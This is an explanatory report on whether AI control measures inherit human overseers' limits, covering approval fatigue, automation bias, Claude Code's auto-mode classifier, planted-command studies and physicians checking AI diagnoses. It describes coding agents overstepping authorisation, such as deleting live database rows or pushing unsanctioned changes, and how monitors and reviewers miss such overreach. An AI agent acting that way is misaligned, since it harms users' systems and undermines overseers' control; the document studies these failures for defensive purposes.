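# Does AI safety based on control inherit the cognitive limits of its human overseers?

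## The claim, and where human judgment enters a safety system

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical methods fall roughly into two families, alignment and control. In alignment, developers train a model to have the behaviour, and ideally the goals and values, that they intended. Control-based safety limits the harm an AI system can do by restricting, checking and stopping it, without assuming that it has good aims.

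An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, such as maintaining a company's software. An alignment researcher wants an agent that would never choose to delete the company's customer database. An engineer working on control accepts that it might, and so withholds the database password, runs the agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that contains mistakes), has a second program watch its commands, and requires a person to approve the risky ones. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they work without anyone knowing the agent's goals. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends control for the near term because it needs no fundamental breakthrough.

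A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but an approval step works only if the reviewer can still tell a dangerous command from a harmless one late in the afternoon, after seeing two hundred harmless ones. Control that relies on such steps may be only as good as the people who carry them out. This is the basis for the claim that AI safety based on control inherits the cognitive limits of its human overseers.

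### Control and oversight

Laws and standards for AI use "control" and "oversight" loosely, often as synonyms. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the management and AI literature to distinguish the two. They define control as action taken before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight takes place either afterwards, when somebody reviews what the system did, or through policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives a firm reasons to avoid the next one. A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent transfer, and oversight when it finds the fraud a day later and reverses the payment.

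They argue that control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who judges in real time what to allow. Predefined limits fail when the specification (the precise statement of what a system must satisfy) has gaps, the control mechanism is faulty, or an adversary finds a way around them. Human control fails through alert fatigue, boredom, lapses of attention, lost skill and slow recognition of problems. If the claim about cognitive limits is right, it should apply most strongly to human control.

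Manheim and Homewood's categories differ slightly from those above. They count a model's trained-in refusals as control because developers install them before release, whereas control-based safety as defined here does not rely on the model's own dispositions. They also classify adversarial testing before release as oversight. In this report, an overseer is a person whose judgment a safety measure uses to approve, rate, correct or stop an AI system, so overseers can take part in what Manheim and Homewood call control as well as what they call oversight.

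### Where a person decides

A human decision point is a place in a safety system where the outcome depends on a person's verdict. Five kinds recur.

| Decision point | What the person must judge | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Rating training data | Which of two outputs is better, or whether an example is harmful | A model learns the mistake |
| Approving actions | Whether this command should run now | A harmful action goes ahead, or useful work stops |
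| Reviewing flagged items | Whether an automated alarm is real | The reviewer dismisses a true alarm, or upholds a false one |
| Setting thresholds | How suspicious an item must look before a monitor stops it | Every later item meets the same wrong setting |
| Deciding on deployment | Whether the evidence as a whole shows a model to be safe enough | A dangerous model goes into use |

Rating training data is more a part of alignment than of control. But control also depends on human ratings, because many of the classifiers that monitor a model are trained on examples that people labelled.

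The five make very different demands. Someone approving commands has seconds for each one and does it all day. Someone setting a threshold can test several values on past data and change the setting next month. A deployment decision may take weeks and involve many people, but the question is far vaguer. So a finding about tired reviewers does not carry over to a deployment panel without further argument.

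Some systems only appear to let a person decide. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to tick a box on a decision the computer has already reached, with a design that gives the person's own judgment no way to affect it. They call the result "a veneer of human oversight". The person's reliability hardly matters in these systems, since their verdict doesn't change the outcome.

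### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that human error enters the system at these points. The strong form is that the system can be no more reliable than the human. The weak form is hard to deny, but a developer can learn little from it alone, because a reviewer's mistakes might remove a tenth of the system's protection or nearly all of it. If the strong form held everywhere, a developer whose reviewers catch half of the harmful actions could never build a system that catches more than half, however good the monitors.

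The fullest catalogue of the human limits comes from Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from UK AISI. People curate a model's data, state the preferences it learns from, audit it, and watch over it at work, and in the paper's view researchers have barely examined the psychology of those judgments. It names five bottlenecks:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgment. The same person rates the same answer differently depending on what they saw beside it.
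- Plural and contested values. Raters disagree because they want different things.
- Limited attention and throughput. AI systems produce more than people can read.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning. It is hard to work out what would have happened if the system had acted otherwise.
- Expertise-limited verification. A person cannot check work that they do not understand.

These problems differ in kind. Hiring more staff would ease the shortage of attention, though it would cost money. More staff with the same training would do little when verification requires expertise they lack. Contested values are not an error, and it is unclear what "as reliable as the human" would mean when two careful people want opposite things. Psychologists have studied bias for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, cites experiments in which an irrelevant extra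 option changes which of the other options people prefer, and an anchor skews their numerical estimates. The paper argues that the same distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial models.

None of this amounts to the strong form of the claim. Voudouris and colleagues call on the field to amplify human signals so that those signals stay reliable once AI surpasses unaided human expertise. This makes sense only if a well-built system can outperform the unaided people in it. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone, rests on the same hope.

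Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to supervise it. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also observe that the person supervising an agent is usually its user, who is trying to get a job done while granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing side effects. One result is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions.

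However, much of control does not require a person to judge an output. Agents already take sequences of actions too long for anyone to approve step by step. Permissions and sandboxes work unattended, and chatbot providers can have a classifier screen replies before users see them. Manheim and Homewood give the older example of a car's fuel injector, which runs far too fast for human supervision. Engineers control it entirely through limits set beforehand.

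The reply is weaker for AI agents than for the injector, which is a known system with a narrow job. Manheim and Homewood think engineers cannot design controls that reliably limit failures when the context changes or nobody has bounded the scope of action. A general-purpose agent with access to a company's computers is much closer to that case. People also have a role at the end of the process, where UK AISI expects that any costly action taken because of an automated filter will eventually need human confirmation. The damage that this confirmation step can do depends on how the checks connect.

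### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Suppose a monitor flags a share *d* of harmful actions. A reviewer sees only the flagged ones and confirms a share *h* of those, and the system stops an action only when the reviewer confirms. These checks are in sequence, and the share of harmful actions that the system stops is

*d* × *h*.

With *d* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.5, the product is 0.45. Neither share can be larger than 1, so the product cannot exceed either of them. The strong claim therefore holds for this arrangement, since the system stops no larger a share of harm than its reviewer does, and here it stops less. The monitor also limits the system, which would stop only 0.9 of the harm even with a perfect reviewer. The same formula applies to an automatic block that a person can lift, with *h* as the share of true alarms for which the person leaves the block in place.

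Now let either check stop an action alone. The reviewer sees everything, and *h* becomes the share of all harmful actions that the reviewer would stop. A harmful action gets through these parallel checks only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the system stops

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The strong claim fails here because the system stops nearly twice as much as the person would alone. It fails even if the reviewer's and monitor's errors are not independent. In the worst case, the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses, and the system still stops 0.9 because the monitor can act without anyone's approval.

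Putting every check in parallel lowers the miss rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong items let through, but raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless or correct items wrongly stopped. If the monitor has a false alarm rate of 2% and the reviewer has one of 10%, checks in sequence wrongly stop 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, of harmless actions. Checks in parallel stop 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. Few companies would keep an agent that stalls so often. Parallel checks are therefore practical where false alarms are rare or do little harm, as with a sandbox that blocks access the agent never needed. Where false alarms do more harm, there is steady pressure to have a person confirm them, which puts the checks back in sequence, where the strong claim is true.

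The weak claim also applies to a fully automatic check, because people chose the threshold that produced *d* = 0.9 and decided what counted as harmful in the monitor's training examples.

### Random, systematic and correlated errors

How far extra checks help depends on the kind of error they are meant to catch. A random error is a slip that could as easily have gone the other way: a reviewer blinks, or misreads a line. A systematic error leans the same way each time, as when raters consistently prefer the more confident of two answers. Let each rater's score equal the true value plus a shared bias *b* plus independent noise with variance σ². Averaging *n* raters gives an expected squared error of

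*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Adding raters shrinks the noise towards zero but doesn't change the bias. UK AISI proposes to study pooled ratings and ratings weighted by the rater's confidence. By this formula, plain pooling reduces only the noise, and weighting reduces the bias only if biased raters are less confident. Manheim and Homewood draw a similar distinction. Reviewers miss a mistake either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to find that type of mistake, and further review helps only with fallibility.

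Two checks have correlated errors when they tend to err on the same items, so the second check adds less than its own accuracy suggests. If three reviewers each miss 30% of harmful items independently, all three miss the same harmful item 2.7% of the time. If they tend to miss the same items, that figure can be as high as 30%.

*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a visual search experiment in which people saw the same display twice. On one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. On another type, double misses were about as common as chance would predict. The same person looked both times, so two different reviewers might do better, but the result suggests that some items are hard in a way that a second look does not fix.

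The same problem affects evidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques are independent safety mechanisms or share failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this concern to safety assessments, which are overall judgments of how likely a model is to be safe to deploy. An assessor who wrongly treats related findings as independent will be overconfident. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start out even, and two experiments would each, taken alone, raise those odds fivefold. If the experiments are independent, the odds become 25 to 1, a 96% chance that the model is safe. If the second only repeats the flaw of the first, the odds stay at 5 to 1, or 83%. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence would then put the risk at 4%, when the evidence supports 17%.

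### Limits of the person who watches

Psychologists studied people who monitor machines long before language models existed, and four of their findings often come up in arguments about AI.

The oldest evidence concerns vigilance. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for submarines missed more of them the longer a watch lasted, though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and in 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments with a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Many later studies found the same pattern.

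Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations for the decline. An observer may lose sensitivity (*d′*, how well they can tell a signal from background) or adopt a stricter criterion (how sure they must be before they respond). Sensitivity is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, after both are converted to standard normal scores. Suppose *d′* = 2. With a neutral criterion, the observer catches 84% of signals and raises false alarms on 16% of non-signals. With a stricter criterion, the same observer catches 50% and raises false alarms on about 2%. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline over a watch is often a shift of this kind, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are. A reviewer whose *h* has fallen to 0.5 may therefore recognize signals as well as ever but say "stop" less readily. The loss to the safety system is the same either way, but the remedy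 differs because rest may not fix a criterion learned from experience.

We can't assume Mackworth's half-hour figure applies to someone reading code, because the classic tasks were simple and sensory, and the chapter reports mixed results for complex ones. Some experiments with many signal sources found almost no decline over several hours, though observers still missed many signals throughout.

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search displays for a target, and misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing one fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as resistant to most attempts to reduce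 it. Haste may explain part of it, since observers can catch their own misses when they get a chance to correct their last response.

Control systems produce this situation. If agents take 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the monitor from before, with *d* = 0.9 and a 2% false alarm rate, would flag 9 harmful actions and about 2,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in two hundred items in the reviewer's queue would be harmful. For half the queue to be harmful, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about one in eleven thousand. If the laboratory miss rates carried over, which is a large assumption, the monitor and reviewer together would stop 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84 of harmful actions when half the queue is harmful, and 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 when 1% is. UK AISI lists this imbalance among the problems it wants researchers to measure, along with the problem that auditors may not know the code they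 are reviewing.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better.

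The report *Automation* describes a comparison of the same events with and without an aid, in which the aid still modestly improved performance whenever it was not in error. The harm came from omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the computer did not point it out. The comparison traced these errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. People with an aid thus tend to miss what the aid misses. In the parallel arrangement above, this makes errors correlated rather than independent, which brings the system down from 0.95 towards the 0.9 that the monitor achieves alone. The participants were student volunteers in a simulator, so the comparison is weak evidence for how large the drop would be among professionals.

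The last of the four is an argument, not an experiment. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. Raising *d* can therefore lower *h*. If a better monitor raises *d* from 0.90 to 0.99, but *h* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because the reviewer gets less practice, the system gets worse, dropping from 0.45 to just under 0.40.

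Those numbers are invented, and the trade-off may not always have that result. But Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained AI use to lost skill and weaker vigilance. They also note that developers use people's responses to AI systems as training data, a complication that Bainbridge's machines did not have. A reviewer who has stopped looking closely may therefore let a harmful action through and also help train the next model to treat it as acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotation of reviewers, and regular practice at doing the task by hand.

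## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent issues commands to edit files, run programs, install software packages and upload finished code to a shared server. Before running a risky command, many agents show the developer a permission prompt, which displays the command and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network.

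The developer has the final say on whether a command runs. To decide well, they have to know what the command will do, whether they asked for it, and whether they could undo it. If they approve a harmful command, a sandbox may contain the damage, and version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project's files, can undo a bad edit. Neither helps much when an agent with access to a company's live systems deletes the customer database.

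### Approval fatigue

Developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence that people don't want the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and these rules were often broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

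*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, which spares people from answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the user had too little information because the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A tool that uses past approvals to infer what its user wants to allow may therefore get it wrong.

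The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's usage data, in which new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving each command with watching where the work is going and stepping in when it goes wrong.

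### How auto mode works

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and by late November the current version of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so that these cannot lead it to a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to err towards blocking. If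 that decision is to block, a second pass reasons through the case at length. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer for approval.

Running the two passes in sequence reduces false alarms but misses more overreach. On its own, the first pass wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which an agent had overreached. Stopping an action only when both passes flagged it cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%.

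No person has to confirm a block before it takes effect, so the human miss rate doesn't cap what the system can stop.

### What 1,053 testers stopped

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

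The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore both stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
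| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either check could stop a command by rejecting it, the two together would stop 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. If both had to reject it, they would stop 137 (13.0%), slightly fewer than the testers alone.

If the testers and the classifier had made their errors independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16. They caught 6, and chance would produce a shortfall that large less than once in a hundred such studies. Some commands were evidently hard for both. However, if the vendor drew on a short list of commands, the 116 misses may consist of a few commands that many testers saw.

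The 13.0% figure also assumes that people would treat a command flagged by the classifier like an ordinary prompt. They might look harder at it, because a warning is rarer and more alarming than a routine request. But to stop even half of the dangerous commands this way, they would have to block 56% of the commands that the classifier correctly flagged, and in the study they stopped only 15% of those commands.

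Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers a break or a change of task when they miss them. Going by these figures, a break would at best return a tired reviewer to stopping about 17% of dangerous commands.

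Even when targets were rare, observers in the visual search experiments missed only 30% of them, but searching was their only task. Anthropic's testers were trying to get code written, and the approval prompts interrupted them.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the results. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and it promotes its newer models for long unattended runs. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. Each saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show which individuals are reliably careful. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how often the testers refused harmless ones.

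People with more at stake may do better. In July 2026 a human maintainer of a public software project refused an unsanctioned change that an AI agent had proposed during a UK AISI test. However, UK AISI's *Incident Report* adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The planted commands may also have made the classifier look better than it is, because they were clearly dangerous. Anthropic worries most about ambiguous failures, in which an agent trying to help goes a step beyond what the user authorised. The March version missed 17% of 52 real actions of this sort, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's engineers wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems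 themselves.

That advice is sensible only if people review high-stakes changes much better than the testers reviewed planted commands. The study did not test this, but it is plausible, since someone about to alter a live database knows the stakes are high and has one decision to make instead of two hundred.

Data from real use also favours auto mode. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

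Whatever the exact rates, engineers can correct a classifier much faster than anyone could retrain a million developers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on deliberately hostile cases and sent some of the ones it missed to Anthropic, which revised it within two weeks. The miss rate over all the cases fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on cases that Anthropic had never seen.

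### What the prompt asks

The users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They evidently push back when they care about the question and can follow it. But developers presumably rejected many of these plans because they wanted something built differently, not because they had spotted a danger.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) supports that reading with a survey of 203 developers. The most common reasons they gave for interrupting their agents were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they had interrupted because of a risky or destructive command.

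Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about commands either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These findings are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general, but they give little reason to expect another warning about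 the risks to help much.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what a change adds and removes, were an exception, and less often let through several of the riskier types of action. A diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, which most permission prompts do not. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Closer attention doesn't help a reviewer when the facts that make a command dangerous are not on the screen.

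*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the display matters. Each of 80 volunteers saw 12 proposed actions in one of four displays. Half of the actions broke the user's stated limits.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
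| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them better also seemed to help, but the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display.

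Even with the most minimal display, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Their only task was to judge actions, and half of the actions were unsafe. The human miss rate that a safety system would inherit therefore varies. Across the two studies, it ranged from 24% to 86%, depending on what people saw, how rare unsafe actions were and what else people were trying to do.

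But the better displays take longer. At 200 prompts a day, the last display would occupy a developer for about 110 minutes, compared with 54 for the first. Few people would keep that up, and they would be less alert than if half of the actions they saw were dangerous. Hossain and colleagues also tried their monitoring software as an automatic block, with no person involved. For one agent, it cut the share of test runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. Their benchmark is small, but the result agrees with Anthropic's study, and they have no stake in auto mode.

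### When asking more often makes things worse

If careful review is slow and attention runs out, a system can lower its own safety by asking too much. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run at once, and a person decides on the rest. The chance that this person judges the *n*th prompt correctly is

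*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of prompts they can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 prompts, right 60% of the time by the 45th, and right 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, and one of them, at a random point in the session, is dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 100, they have a 56% chance of stopping it, which is the average of *r*(*n*) over the session. If the guard forwards only the 25 commands it scores as riskiest, the reviewer never tires, so the chance of stopping the dangerous command equals the chance that it is among the 25. That chance rises to 80% if the guard includes the dangerous command 80% of the time, but falls to 25% if the guard chooses at random.

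Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen to be hard and scored by an AI model.

| Prompts before tiring (*C*) | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are high because two-thirds of the actions in this set count as dangerous. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, a decent guard could send developers far fewer of them.

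As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on measurements of people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies and found that their ranking changed with the assumed strength of fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, as the model requires, but they started by catching about 17% of dangerous commands, not 100%. Turan's guard can only allow an action or ask about it, so at that rate even well-chosen prompts would leave most dangerous commands running. Auto mode can also refuse an action, which lets the system stop more dangerous commands than its reviewers would, something no schedule of prompts could do.

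### Confident reviewers with time to check

The remedies so far assume that a developer who is rested, well informed and not interrupted too often will notice what is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

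Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They went beyond the compulsory checking step in 65 tasks, but their extra checks were often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they failed to see what the evidence meant.

Participants were also confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. A safety system that asks for a second opinion only when the reviewer is unsure would therefore have missed most of these errors. Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants had found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 on those where they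 missed it.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The problem seems to be limited expertise more than limited vigilance, and showing developers fewer approval prompts would do little about it.

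A visible failure did make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at most. The fix rate rose from 28% in the first round of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. Real developers seldom get such feedback on what they missed.

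The tasks were short and artificial. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues planted. They also studied finished code, not commands awaiting approval. With code, unlike an approved command, another developer or a later test may still find the defect before it does any harm.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

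In auto mode, developers no longer approve most individual commands, but people still define what should be blocked. Anthropic wrote the default policy, which has more than twenty rules for blocking actions. They cover irreversible deletion, sending private data outside the company, weakening security settings, and changing shared systems without review. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, administrators and developers can add their own rules in ordinary prose and require an approval prompt for chosen commands, while the classifier handles the rest.

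Users can also lift some blocks, though not all, by asking for the exact action that was blocked. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user names that operation, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". In most of the March version's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some overreach when the request was deliberately ambiguous. People therefore make part of the approval decision when they write the initial instruction, rather than at the approval prompt, and they may write it without thinking about permissions.

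Writing rules suits people better than answering prompts, because a security team can take its time when writing rules. But the team may not agree on what the rules should be. Turan had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. AI personas are a poor substitute for real reviewers, but a start-up and a bank would probably differ in much the same way.

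Human judgment also shaped the test that produced the 17% miss rate. Anthropic collected the 52 overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overreaching actions that nobody noticed never entered the set, so the classifier's performance on mistakes that people overlook is unknown.

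## Physicians checking an AI's diagnosis

Medicine is a fairer test of human review than permission prompts are. Physicians are trained to diagnose, and they are already working on a diagnosis when they see the AI's advice. Researchers have also run randomized trials in which the physician makes the final decision.

A program reads a scan or a written case and suggests a diagnosis, which the physician can accept, change or ignore. The physician must judge whether the suggestion fits the patient, which usually means working out much of the diagnosis again. A mistake may be discovered later, when another test comes back negative, a colleague disagrees or the treatment fails. That can take years, for example when a missed growth in the bowel causes no symptoms. The trials below stop at the diagnosis, so they measure only the physician's initial check.

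### Wrong advice in randomized trials

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside ordinary reference sources, but did not have to. Half of the physicians got unaltered suggestions, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

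Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If physicians did as well on those as the first group did, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error, or 54% based on the adjusted difference. That is still far better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 14% of dangerous commands. However, some physicians may never have looked at the wrong suggestions. The trial also had no group working without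 AI, so it cannot show how many of the cases physicians would have got right unaided.

Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

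| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the AI and its errors, so the table doesn't predict what would happen with any real product.

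*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which an AI's fluent explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that trials like Qazi's show the effect of wrong information from any source. The same wrong diagnosis from a respected consultant might have misled the physicians just as badly, in which case "automation bias" is the wrong name for the effect.

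Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving people identical wrong advice and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. If automation bias contributes, people should defer more when they think the advice came from an AI. A group given no advice would show how hard the cases are on their own.

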